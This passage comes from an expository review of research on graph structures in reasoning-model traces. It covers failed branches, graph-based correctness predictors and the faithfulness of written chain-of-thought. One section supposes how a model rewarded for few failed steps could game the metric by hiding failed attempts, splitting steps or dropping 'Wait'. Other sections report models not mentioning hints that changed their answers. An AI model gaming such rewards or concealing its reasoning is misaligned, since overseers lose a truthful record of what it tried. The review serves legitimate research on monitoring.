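To find out whether failed attempts do harm, the researchers edited the traces. They took 80 traces in which DeepSeek R1 had got a HARP problem wrong and 160 in which GPT oss 120B had. Claude marked where each failed branch began. The researchers then cut off everything after the first failed branch, or after the last one, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the failed branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer, in percent:

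| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the branch raised the chance of a right answer by 8 to 14 points. Unlike selection, deletion changes the model's context, so it can show that something in the deleted text was hurting accuracy. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model's earlier mistakes still affect its reasoning after it backtracks.

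The experiment lacks a control that deletes a passage of the same length from elsewhere in the trace. The failed branch came at the end of the text the model continued from, so deleting it also returned the model to an earlier point in a trace that had led to a wrong answer. That may help whatever the deleted text contained. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a small model continue from the beginnings of its own wrong traces, without looking for failed branches. The model answered 50.3% of the questions correctly when it started afresh, 38.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a wrong trace, and 70.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a right trace.

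The summaries could in principle separate the effect of knowing that an approach failed from the effect of reading the whole attempt. For DeepSeek R1, a summary was almost as good as deletion, which suggests that the details of the attempt caused most of the harm. But for GPT oss at the first failed branch, using a summary lost most of the gain from deletion, and it isn't clear why.

All the edited traces had also ended in wrong answers. Failed attempts can be useful, and the useful ones are more likely to be in traces that ended in right answers. In the example above, finding that 4 times 6 is 24 shows that the two numbers must be further apart. Deleting such a step from a successful trace might lower the chance of a right answer.

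An experiment that put mistakes in the prompt gives better evidence that they affect later reasoning. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these, and asked for a new solution. Across 11 models and eight tasks, accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points, and for most models it still fell substantially when the prompt said that the solution was wrong. When the task was to combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were more similar in structure to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were.

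This supports Feng and colleagues' explanation, though a complete wrong solution by another model differs from a branch that a model has abandoned itself. The strongest models also lost the fewest points. After seeing one wrong solution, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six points on any of four sets of competition problems, while GPT oss 20B lost more than 25 on each. So the effect may be small in today's best models.

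### Good reasons to give up

The failed-step fraction counts all abandoned attempts alike, even though a model is right to drop a hopeless approach and may miss the answer by dropping a promising one. Li and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they used puzzles with a limited number of possible moves. A language model translated each step into a standard form, and a program then checked whether a correct solution was still reachable.

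Abandoning a promising branch was only weakly associated with wrong answers. Among traces of the same length on the same kind of puzzle, the odds of a wrong answer were only 1.07 times as high when Qwen3-8B had done this. It mainly wasted text, since the model usually reached the answer some other way. The odds were 2.9 times as high when the model had derived something that its earlier steps ruled out, and about 10 times as high when it had committed to an answer that contradicted its own results or the puzzle.

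Li and colleagues didn't calculate the failed-step fraction, which measures how much of a trace is abandoned, including the hopeless branches. It might well have predicted errors on their puzzles too. But their results suggest that unsupported steps are the more serious problem, and a model can make those without abandoning any branch.

Backtracking may also be a symptom of trouble that began earlier. In *AbductionBench* (2026), eight models looked for the best explanation of some evidence. Around the middle of a trace, branching and backtracking were more common when the answer was wrong, which agrees with Feng and colleagues. But unresolved contradictions were more common in the traces with wrong answers from the first steps. The comparison covers different questions within the same dataset, so harder questions could explain part of both differences.

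Training can make a model both backtrack more and answer better. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, rewarded models for correct answers, for accounting for the evidence, and for reasoning from the evidence to an explanation. One of the models, a small version of DeepSeek R1, improved by an average of 7.3 points across 11 new tasks. The average score a judge model gave its backtracking rose from 0.69 to 1.09, although the training didn't reward backtracking. This is consistent with the finding that a given model's better traces contain fewer failed steps, but it means that a developer can't assume a model with fewer failed steps is a better one.

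### If developers rewarded a low fraction

Feng and colleagues did not train a model on the failed-step fraction, and they leave open how to produce traces with fewer failures. A model that earned a reward for a low fraction could get it in several ways without reasoning any better:

- It could leave failed attempts out of the written trace. Without steps 2 and 3, the example above would score 0 instead of 0.33, with the same answer.
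- It could split its successful steps. If the other four steps became eight, the fraction would fall from 2/6 to 2/10.
- It could stop saying that an attempt had failed, which would make the attempt harder for Claude to recognize.
- It could stick with its first approach, right or wrong.

The last of these is the most harmful, because it would stop the model from correcting its mistakes. Developers could discourage it by also rewarding correct answers, since a model that never changed course would lose that reward on hard questions. But that wouldn't discourage the first trick, because a model that privately rules out 4 and 6 and writes only the successful steps still gets both rewards in full.

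The deletion experiment suggests that a cleaner trace might sometimes help the model, because it would have fewer old mistakes to read. On a hard problem, though, a model may need to write out an attempt to detect that the attempt fails. People who read the trace to check on the model would also lose their record of what it had tried. Feng and colleagues assume that a trace reflects how the model reached its answer, and a reward for hiding failures would make that assumption less likely to hold.

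## Predicting correctness from graph shape alone

The failed-step fraction depends on Claude's reading of each step, so it can't show how well a graph's shape alone predicts correctness. A stricter test hides the text of the steps from the predictor. Banfi and colleagues did this with a system called CoT2Graph, which uses the position of each step and the links between steps to predict whether the final answer is right.

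### Traces as trees

CoT2Graph builds on LCoT2Tree, a system that Jiang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025). A language model, DeepSeek-V3, summarizes each trace as a numbered list of key steps. A program splits the trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". DeepSeek-V3 then matches each piece to the numbered steps and labels it as continuing, exploring, backtracking or checking. Each piece becomes one or more nodes in a tree, and each node's step number sets its depth. If a model works through steps 1, 2 and 3 and then returns to step 2, the new node for step 2 starts a second branch from step 1.

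The researchers collected 2,000 traces from each of five models on each of four benchmarks. Half of the traces had right answers, so guessing would score 50%. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, length alone predicted correctness with 74.1% accuracy in mathematics, and the tree raised this to 80.8%. The gain was largest on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 72.4%. In programming it rose by less than a point, from 81.6% to 82.2%. The average gain ranged from 3.9 to 8.3 points across the five models.

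The difficulty of the questions may explain part of this. The trees distinguished mathematics traces from science traces with 83.5% accuracy, while length did no better than chance. If models do worse in some MMLU-Pro subjects than in others, a network could identify the subject from the tree and predict "wrong" for the hard ones. Some questions also appear many times in the data. The programming traces came from only 167 problems, and Jiang and colleagues don't say whether they kept traces of the same problem from appearing in both the training and test sets.

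### How CoT2Graph works

A tree allows each step only one parent, so it can't show a step that combines two earlier results. CoT2Graph uses a general graph instead, and builds it in three stages:

1. A program splits the trace into steps at words such as "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", and joins any piece shorter than 100 characters to the next one. The average trace from one model had 62 steps.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads every pair of steps and decides how the earlier one relates to the later one. The later step may follow from the earlier one (inference), use it as background, comment on it (observation), plan or check the reasoning (meta-reflection), or repeat it. The two may also be unrelated. Llama rates the strength of each link from 0 to 10.
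3. The program merges steps that repeat each other into a single node, which keeps the links of both. About 11% of nodes belonged to such a group.

The second stage takes the most computation. A trace with 62 steps has 1,891 pairs, and labelling a trace took over two minutes on a consumer graphics card.

A graph neural network then makes the prediction. It starts with six numbers for each node, which describe the step's position in the trace and how many links enter and leave it. In each round, the network updates each node's numbers using those of the nodes that point to it, weighted by the type and strength of the links. After two rounds, each node's numbers reflect steps up to two links away. The network averages these over the whole graph and turns the result into a probability that the answer is right. Unlike the failed-step fraction or a topological measure, this method doesn't require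 deciding in advance which feature of the graph matters.

### Better than length, but by how much?

Banfi and colleagues tested CoT2Graph on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with traces from three small models. Two of the models had learned to imitate DeepSeek R1, and the third, MiMo, had learned by reinforcement learning. These are the accuracies in predicting whether an answer was right, in percent:

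| Model that wrote the traces | Length alone | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MiMo 7B | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

CoT2Graph predicts correctness 3.4 to 7.8 points better than trace length does. But the test set did not have equal numbers of correct and incorrect traces, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports the share that were correct, so we can't compare these figures with the base rate.

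*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that DeepSeek 14B averaged about 61% over 25 runs on GPQA-Diamond, a smaller set of GPQA questions. This is only a rough guide to its accuracy in the CoT2Graph experiment, but if the rate was similar there, always guessing that the answer was right would have beaten length as a predictor and come within about four points of CoT2Graph.

Banfi and colleagues also report macro F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Random guessing scores at most about 50 on this measure. CoT2Graph scored 62.0 on DeepSeek 7B's traces, 58.2 on DeepSeek 14B's and only 51.5 on MiMo's. CoT2Graph's 64.8% accuracy on MiMo's traces is therefore probably due mostly to the uneven mix of right and wrong answers in those traces.

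There was also apparently only one trace per question, so some of CoT2Graph's accuracy could come from differences in difficulty.

### Shape or labels?

The predictor never sees the text, but Llama does. To find out what the prediction relies on, the researchers removed parts of the input and repeated the test on DeepSeek 7B's traces:

| What the predictor receives | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Counts of nodes and edges, density and similar totals (random forest) | 58.3 |
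| The same totals (logistic regression) | 60.5 |
| Length alone | 65.9 |
| The graph without link types | 66.1 |
| Averages of the node and link features, ignoring which steps are linked | 68.4 |
| The full graph | 70.5 |

Simple totals, including density (the share of possible links that are present), did clearly worse than length. The graph without link types did about as well as length, even though it still had Llama's strength ratings. So nearly all of CoT2Graph's advantage over length depends on Llama's link-type labels, and a label such as "inference" is a judgement about the content of two steps. Knowing which steps link to which seems to add only about two points to the averages.

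These differences are small compared with the noise. The researchers split 545 traces into training and test sets in 11 ways, with 100 test traces each time, and the accuracy of most versions varied by three to five points from split to split. Hiding only the "inference" labels lowered accuracy to 63.0%, which is worse than hiding every label. It's hard to see why that would happen, so I would put little weight on any gap of two or three points.

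In another experiment, structure alone predicted correctness little better than chance on average. Jaulmes and Alam (2026), in *LCoT-GV*, drew links with a small classifier that judges whether one passage implies or contradicts another. They used 8,000 traces, half of them right. When their network received only structural features, such as each step's position and its number of parents and children, its average accuracy was 53% to 55% for the three models they studied. It did better than chance only on programming, at 66% to 70%. With a numerical summary of each step's meaning, the averages rose to 75% to 78%.

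This result shows that a graph's predictive value can depend heavily on who draws the links and how, but it doesn't prove that shape is uninformative. The network's input included each step's number, from which it could have estimated the trace's length. In similar data from Jiang and colleagues, length alone predicted correctness 58% to 82% of the time. A network that fails to pick up even that signal may have learned badly.

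Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, using 347,496 traces from six models. Their graph networks received much more information than the graph's shape, including numbers from inside the model that wrote each trace. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best graph network scored 0.659, a simpler network that read the steps in order scored 0.653, and a network that read the text scored 0.672.

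### Are the links right?

The accuracy of Llama's labels matters if CoT2Graph depends on them. Banfi and colleagues compared Llama's labels for 95 links from three traces with the majority vote of three annotators: one of the paper's authors, an outside volunteer and a Claude model. The labels matched the vote on 85.3% of the links, about as often as the two human annotators agreed with each other (84.2%).

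However, the sample had roughly equal numbers of most types of link, whereas most pairs of steps in a long trace probably have no link at all. Llama called 19 of the sampled pairs unrelated, and the annotators found a relation in three of these. If Llama called 1,500 pairs in a typical trace unrelated and was wrong at the same rate, the graph would lack about 240 links. Three cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but they show how a labeller can agree well with people on a balanced sample and still produce a rather inaccurate graph.

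The sample also included only one link that Llama had labelled as repetition, so it barely tests the labels used to decide which steps to merge. The annotators did not check the strength ratings.

### Training on one model and testing on another

If certain shapes went with sound reasoning in general, a network trained on one model's traces should work on another's. These are CoT2Graph's macro F1 scores:

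| Trained on traces from | Tested on DeepSeek 7B | Tested on DeepSeek 14B | Tested on MiMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.0 | 56.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 57.3 | 58.2 | 45.8 |
| MiMo | 60.7 | 54.1 | 51.5 |

Banfi and colleagues' network scored 60.7 when trained on MiMo's traces and tested on DeepSeek 7B's, but only 50.0 the other way round. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning gives MiMo's traces more varied structures, from which the network learns more general patterns.

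A simpler explanation is that MiMo's answers are hard to predict whatever the network trains on. None of the three networks did much better than guessing on MiMo's traces, and switching models lowered the score by almost the same amount in both directions. On DeepSeek 7B's traces, the network trained on MiMo scored 1.3 points less than the one trained on DeepSeek 7B. On MiMo's traces, the network trained on DeepSeek 7B scored 1.5 points less than the one trained on MiMo. The 60.7 is still good evidence that some of what a network learns from MiMo's traces also helps on DeepSeek 7B's.

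### Errors inside a step

The researchers also trained a network to use the graph to judge individual steps. GPT-5 Mini had labelled each step as relevant, redundant or irrelevant, and separately as correct, partly wrong or wrong. The network identified 65.2% of the relevant steps and 66.5% of the redundant ones, where guessing would get about half. But it identified only 7.0% of the partly wrong steps and 7.9% of the wrong ones.

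An invented example shows why errors are so hard to see. Suppose that a trace contains these steps:

1. The shirt costs £40 and the shop takes off 15%, which is £8.
2. So the sale price is £32.
3. Delivery adds £5, so the total is £37.

Step 1 is wrong, because 15% of £40 is £6 and the total should be £39. But step 2 still follows from step 1, and step 3 from step 2, so correcting the numbers would leave the graph unchanged. Redundancy is easier to detect because it is a relation between steps. If a fourth step repeated that the sale price is £32, it would link to step 2.

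An error can change the graph if the model notices it and goes back, or if it leads to a contradiction that needs more checking. The errors that leave no trace in the graph are those the model never notices, and they are also the most likely to spoil the final answer. Jiang and colleagues found the same problem with their trees, where some traces had a good structure but a wrong answer because the model had misread the question or miscalculated.

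The figures of 7% and 8% may exaggerate the problem. If most steps are correct, a network can do well in training by labelling nearly everything "correct", even if it has learned to detect a weak sign of error. Banfi and colleagues found some evidence of such a sign. Steps that seemed to come before something they depended on were about seven percentage points more common among wrong steps than correct ones. All links start out pointing forwards, so a step can appear out of order only where merging repeated steps has created a loop. The measure may partly detect places where the model went back over its work.

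Graphs of the computation inside a model can reveal more. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used features of such graphs to detect wrong steps by Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC was 0.92 for arithmetic and 0.70 for school mathematics problems, compared with 0.76 and 0.63 for the best of the other methods they tried. Besides the graph's shape, the features included how active parts of the model were and how confident it was. The signs of error differed between kinds of task.

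### Choosing between five answers

Banfi and colleagues also tried CoT2Graph in best-of-n selection. They had DeepSeek 7B answer each of 600 MMLU-Pro questions five times, trained CoT2Graph on 70% of the questions, and used it to pick an answer to each of the rest:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the five answers | 43.2 |
| Outcome reward model | 50.8 |
| CoT2Graph | 54.5 |
| CoT2Graph combined with entropy | 56.1 |
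| Always picking a right answer if there is one | 68.3 |

An outcome reward model is a language model trained to score a whole answer. Entropy measures how uncertain the answering model was about each word as it wrote. Entropy was only weakly correlated with CoT2Graph's score, which may be why combining the two helped.

CoT2Graph closes 45% of the gap between the average and the best possible result, which is the best evidence that its graphs contain more than the difficulty of the question. Its lead over the reward model is less impressive because CoT2Graph had trained on the same model's answers to questions from the same benchmark, while the reward model was an existing general-purpose one. The lead is also only seven questions out of about 180.

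The experiment doesn't include a majority vote, and the results for LCoT2Tree suggest that this matters. Jiang and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer difficult mathematics problems ten times each. Picking the answer with the highest-scoring tree gave 66.0% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a plain majority vote. Weighting each vote by its tree score gave 82.5%. The percentages suggest that there were 97 problems, so the gain over the plain vote would be two problems. For another model, QwQ-32B, the weighted and plain votes both gave 71.2%.

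A structural score may be more useful in programming, where correct programs can be written in many ways and a simple vote doesn't work. DeepSeek scored 61.5% when picking the answer with the best-scoring tree, compared with 56.9% when picking the shortest answer.

### Early plans and overloaded steps

To see what CoT2Graph relies on, Banfi and colleagues used GNNExplainer, which looks for the few nodes a network needs to reach the same prediction. When CoT2Graph correctly predicted that an answer was right, the important nodes were mostly in the first 20% to 25% of the trace, and many of them restated the problem or divided it into parts. When it correctly predicted that an answer was wrong, the important nodes were nearer the middle and tended to be steps that drew on many earlier ones.

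GNNExplainer explains the network's predictions, not the reasoning of the model that wrote the trace, so it doesn't show that models should plan early or avoid combining too many results in one step. A difficult question may require a model to combine many results, and the model may get it wrong for some other reason. A confused model may also refer back to everything it has tried. Banfi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that steps combining many results cause errors. They could test this by having a model rewrite an overloaded step as several smaller ones, continue from there, and seeing whether it gets more answers right than after a rewrite that leaves the structure alone.

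LCoT2Tree's error patterns are even harder to turn into advice. Wrong answers were associated with too many branches from one node and repeated work on the same step, but also with too little branching and skipped intermediate steps. The right amount of branching presumably depends on the problem.

Neither group trained a model to produce graphs that score well. If a developer did, the model could open every trace with a plan and then ignore it. It could also change the graph without changing its reasoning, because both systems use words such as "Wait" to decide where one step ends and the next begins. If the model stopped writing "Wait", it would appear to take fewer steps.

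## Is the graph on the page the one the model used?

CoT2Graph and the failed-step fraction predict whether an answer is right, and researchers can check those predictions against an answer key. They can't check faithfulness this way, because nobody has a record of the reasoning a model actually used. Instead, they have to change something and see whether the model's behaviour changes, or take measurements inside the model.

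Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. A graph drawn from a trace that doesn't mention the hint could represent the text perfectly and still leave out the hint that changed the answer.

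### Comparing what a step needs with what the model relies on

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) turns this idea into a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro first reads a finished solution and identifies each step's support, the smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the problem, is enough to derive it. A step is answer-reaching if a chain of support links leads from it to the answer, and off-path otherwise.

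The researchers then measure what the model relies on. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Liu and colleagues compute these probabilities for each step under three conditions, in which the model sees the problem alone, the problem and the step's support, or the problem and all the earlier steps. They measure how far the probabilities move using KL divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. This gives two numbers for each step:

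- D₂ is the divergence between the probabilities with the support and those with the problem alone. It measures the dependence that the graph accounts for.
- D₁ is the divergence between the probabilities with all the earlier steps and those with only the support. It measures the dependence that the graph leaves out.

Unfaithfulness is the total of D₁ over all steps and the answer, divided by the combined total of D₁ and D₂. Inefficiency is the share of that combined total from off-path steps.

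For example, suppose a model has to find the cost of three pens at £2 each and two notebooks at £5 each. With invented values for D₁ and D₂, its solution might look like this:

| Step | Support | D₂ | D₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The pens cost £6 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The notebooks cost £10 | None | 0 | 1 |
| 3. The notebooks cost £4 more than the pens | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Answer: £16 | 1 and 2 | 5 | 1 |

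The combined total is 10. D₁ makes up 2 of the 10, so unfaithfulness is 20%. Step 3 is off-path and makes up 3 of the 10, so inefficiency is 30%.

The paper derives both scores from five views of the graph, which differ in what each step may depend on besides the problem:

| View | Answer-reaching steps and the answer | Off-path steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F | All earlier steps | All earlier steps |
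| F_Y | All earlier steps | Their support |
| H | Their support | Their support |
| H_Y | Their support | Nothing |
| B | Nothing | Nothing |

Each row differs from the row above it in only one entry, so the divergence between neighbouring views isolates one kind of dependence. For example, going from F to F_Y removes only what off-path steps take from outside their support.

Step 2 of the example shows a weakness in the unfaithfulness score. The price of the notebooks doesn't depend on the price of the pens, but a model that has just dealt with the pens is more likely to turn to the notebooks next and to word the step in the same way. This is normal in writing, yet it counts as unfaithful, which may partly explain why ordinary solutions by Qwen3-30B had average unfaithfulness scores of 18% to 26%.

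The score can also miss the most familiar kind of unfaithfulness, where the model goes straight from the prompt to the answer. All five views include the problem, so if a model recognizes the question and recalls the answer, the answer will be about equally predictable from every view, and D₁ and D₂ will both be small. The unfaithfulness score is then a ratio of two small numbers and could be high or low.

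### Hidden hints and unused steps

To test the score, Liu and colleagues gave models secret help and told them not to mention it. In one condition, the prompt said that an expert endorsed a particular answer, which was the one the model had already given without help. In another, the prompt contained an outline of the model's own earlier solution. These are the average unfaithfulness scores for Qwen3-30B, in percent, on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions about Wikipedia passages:

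| Dataset and part scored | No help | Hidden answer | Hidden outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, answer only | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| MATH, whole response | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2, answer only | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Omni-MATH-2, whole response | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, answer only | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, whole response | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

As the researchers had predicted, a hidden answer raised the score for the answer, and a hidden outline raised the score for the whole response. But most of the changes were small, and averages don't show how well the score would pick out a single unfaithful response. The model would probably have given the endorsed answer anyway, so it isn't clear how much the hint influenced it.

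A third condition avoids that problem. The researchers told the model in the prompt that an expert considered its original answer wrong, and they looked only at cases where it then changed its answer. For Ministral 3 8B, the answer's unfaithfulness rose from 15% to 33%. For Qwen3-30B, it rose from 2.7% to 5.1% on the Wikipedia questions, but the increases on both sets of math problems were within the margin of error.

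Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to correctness. With Qwen3-30B, wrong answers tended to have slightly lower answer unfaithfulness than right ones on the two mathematics sets, and higher on the Wikipedia questions. Unfaithfulness scores for the whole response showed the opposite pattern. So a low unfaithfulness score may indicate that the graph describes the model's reasoning, but not that the answer is right.

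The answer's unfaithfulness did correlate with how uncertain the model was about the answer's tokens, at between 0.33 and 0.80 depending on the model and dataset. Some of this correlation may come from how D₁ is calculated. When a model is almost certain of a token under every condition, the probabilities can barely change, so D₁ stays near zero.

Off-path steps did little harm. When the researchers deleted them and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. Feng and colleagues got larger gains from deleting failed branches, but only in traces that had ended in wrong answers. Off-path steps also aren't all failures, since step 3 in the example above is true but unnecessary.

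Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct solutions, adding a training term that favoured steps the model could predict from their support. The added term barely affected unfaithfulness. On MATH, unfaithfulness rose from 17.3% to 19.8% after ordinary training on correct solutions, and to 19.7% with the added term. Deleting off-path steps from the training examples worked better, lowering inefficiency to 10.0%, compared with 16.8% after ordinary training. Neither method reduced accuracy.

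All these scores depend on the graph that DeepSeek draws. When GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash drew graphs of the same solutions, each pair of the three models agreed closely on the links, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95. This is much better evidence than Banfi and colleagues had for their links, although three models with the same instructions could share mistakes. The solutions were also easy to divide, because the prompt required numbered steps with a stated goal and result. The main findings held when the researchers dropped that requirement for one model on MATH.

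### Looking for a graph inside the model

Other researchers look for dependencies in the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, studied whether these numbers contain information about a problem's directed acyclic graph (DAG), a graph whose links have a direction and never form a cycle. Their main test used ProofWriter, a collection of logic puzzles solved by applying stated rules to stated facts. Each puzzle comes with a proof, so the researchers knew which statements depended on which.

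The researchers gave a model the facts and rules, followed by one statement from the proof, and recorded the model's internal activity at that statement. They then trained probes, which are very simple predictors, to recover from these recordings how deep each statement lies in the proof, how many steps separate two statements, and whether a link joins them directly. The probes worked best on the model's middle layers. They did much worse when the model was given only the statement, and worse still when the probes had only word counts, so the wording of the statements alone can't explain the result.

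The researchers also applied the probes while Qwen3-14B was solving puzzles. At first, the probes recovered the proof equally well whether the final answer would be right or wrong. As the model wrote more, recovery improved in the runs that ended in right answers and stayed roughly flat in those that ended in wrong ones. However, the two groups of runs cover different puzzles, and the proofs of harder puzzles may be harder to recover.

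A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Zhong and colleagues tried changing the model's internal activity. After Qwen3-4B had written 384 tokens, they nudged the activity in the direction that made the probes' output match the correct proof, then let the model continue. They ran three continuations for each of 121 puzzles that the model had originally got wrong. Without a nudge, 47 of the 363 continuations reached the right answer. One nudge raised this to 63, and two more nudges later in the trace raised it to 73. Nudging hardly changed the number of right answers on puzzles that the model had originally got right.

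This suggests that the internal structure affects behaviour, but about 80% of the continuations on the difficult puzzles still failed. The nudges were also based on the correct proof, so they may have given the model information about the solution. Comparing them with random nudges of the same size and with nudges towards a wrong proof would help show how much the graph itself matters.

The experiment does not test whether the written reasoning is faithful, because the probes target the puzzle's correct proof rather than the argument the model wrote. A model could represent the correct proof internally and write something else.

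### Detecting wrong steps from internal graphs

Zhao and colleagues' classifier detects wrong steps from graphs of the model's internal activity. To draw these graphs, they replace parts of Llama 3.1 8B with components that do nearly the same job but break the activity into features that people can often interpret. For example, one feature might be active when the model is about to multiply. For each written step, a program traces which features influenced the output and draws these influences as a graph.

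On true-or-false logic expressions, the classifier again beat the other methods tested, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.59. But those methods used the model's output probabilities or raw internal activity, not the text of the steps. For the school problems, Llama 3.3 70B read the solutions and labeled the wrong steps, and people checked a large sample of the labels. A large model reading the text would almost certainly score better on those problems than the graph classifier's 0.70, partly because a similar model produced the labels used for scoring.

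If we set the classifier to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also flags 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in school mathematics. It doesn't transfer well between tasks. When trained on arithmetic, it had an AUROC of 0.57 on school mathematics, and when trained on school mathematics, it did slightly worse than chance on logic expressions.

The graph's shape was its least useful part, at least in arithmetic. Removing measurements of how the features were connected lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing measurements of how active and influential the features were instead lowered it to 0.883.

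An internal graph can give researchers a way to intervene in the model's computation, which reading its text can't. In one problem, Llama had to compute 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers switched that feature off, Llama added first and got the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature. Two examples can't show how often such repairs would work, but they are good evidence that these features helped to cause these errors.

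Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare the internal and written reasoning directly in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They make two graphs of each trace, with one node per sentence. In one graph, each node summarizes the computation at a few important tokens in the sentence. In the other, each node summarizes the model's internal representation of the whole sentence. The more the graphs differ, the more likely their detector is to call the trace unfaithful. They report that it outperformed other detectors on four datasets.

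In these graphs, though, a program links each sentence to the next one, and to later ones according to how similar they are, so a link doesn't mean that one sentence supports another. The test labels are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, since nobody knows the model's true reasoning. The results therefore show that the system agrees with people's judgements about those signs, which may not cover every kind of unfaithful trace.

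### Running the graph to get the answer

Another approach makes the graph produce the answer. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained models to write graphs that a program can run. For the pens and notebooks, the graph would have nodes for the quantities and prices, two nodes that multiply, and one that adds their results. The program carries out these operations and returns the last node's value, 16, as the answer.

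If the program's result is the only answer a user sees, the graph is certain to be what produced it. In some experiments, however, the researchers also had the model state an answer of its own after the graph. They could then compare the accuracy of the two. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, in percent, when it had only seen two examples in its prompt and after full training:

| Task | Prompted: graph | Prompted: stated answer | Trained: graph | Trained: stated answer |
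| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iGSM | 5.2 | 56.5 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| MATH | 13.7 | 89.1 | 29.4 | 29.8 |
| ProofWriter | 82.8 | 92.4 | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| GSM8K+ | 10.8 | 21.2 | 44.3 | 0.2 |

On iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems, the prompted model's stated answer was right more than ten times as often as the result of running its graph. So at least nine in ten of its right answers must have come with a graph that gave a different result or couldn't run. After training, the two accuracies were almost the same.

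Matching accuracies don't show that the stated answer came from the graph. Two methods that are each right on about 68% of the problems could both be right on as few as about 36% of them. Training also directly rewarded agreement between the graph's result and the stated answer. The model earned 3 points if the graph gave the right result, 3 if the stated answer was right, and 3 if the two agreed, plus points for a valid format and for using the same values as a reference graph.

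Training that improves the match between a model's stated answers and its graphs can also make those answers much less accurate. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the prompted model stated the right answer 89% of the time. After training, its stated answers agreed much better with its graphs, but only 30% were right.

For a stronger test, Senatorov and colleagues edited the graphs, using a method from *Breaking the Chain* (2026). They replaced a node or an operation, showed the model the edited graph with the original question, and checked whether its answer changed to the edited graph's result. If the answer ignores the edit, the model probably got it from the question. On iGSM, the results for Qwen3-4B were:

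| | Prompted | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer matches the model's own graph | 6.4% | 90.4% |
| Answer matches the edited graph | 64.6% | 64.7% |
| Passes both tests, as the paper scores them | 1.1% | 48.3% |

Training made the model's answers agree with its own graphs, which the model was rewarded for, but it didn't make the model any more likely to follow an edited graph. On MATH, however, training raised the share of answers that followed an edit from 42% to 54%. (The percentages in the last column can't all refer to the same set of cases. If they did, at least 55% of cases would pass both tests.)

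A model can also fail the editing test even if it uses the graph. The nodes for operations don't contain their results, so the model has to work out the answer without writing any intermediate values, and it may make a mistake. But the trained model did this correctly for 90% of its own graphs, so such mistakes probably don't explain most of the failures on edited graphs.

GSM8K+ consists of school word problems in which the symbols +, −, × and ÷ have new meanings, explained in the prompt. For example, a + b might mean a + b − 2. After training, Qwen3-4B's graphs gave the right result 44.3% of the time, but its stated answers were right only 0.2% of the time, and 42.0% of them matched the answers to the original problems. The researchers conclude that the model had memorized the original answers and was not using its graphs.

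Another explanation is that the model read its own graph but gave the symbols their usual meanings. It would then also arrive at the original answers about as often as its graphs were right. It would fail the editing test too, because that test uses the new meanings. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by editing the graphs and checking whether the stated answers match what the edited graphs give under ordinary arithmetic.

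### Which tasks fit an executable graph?

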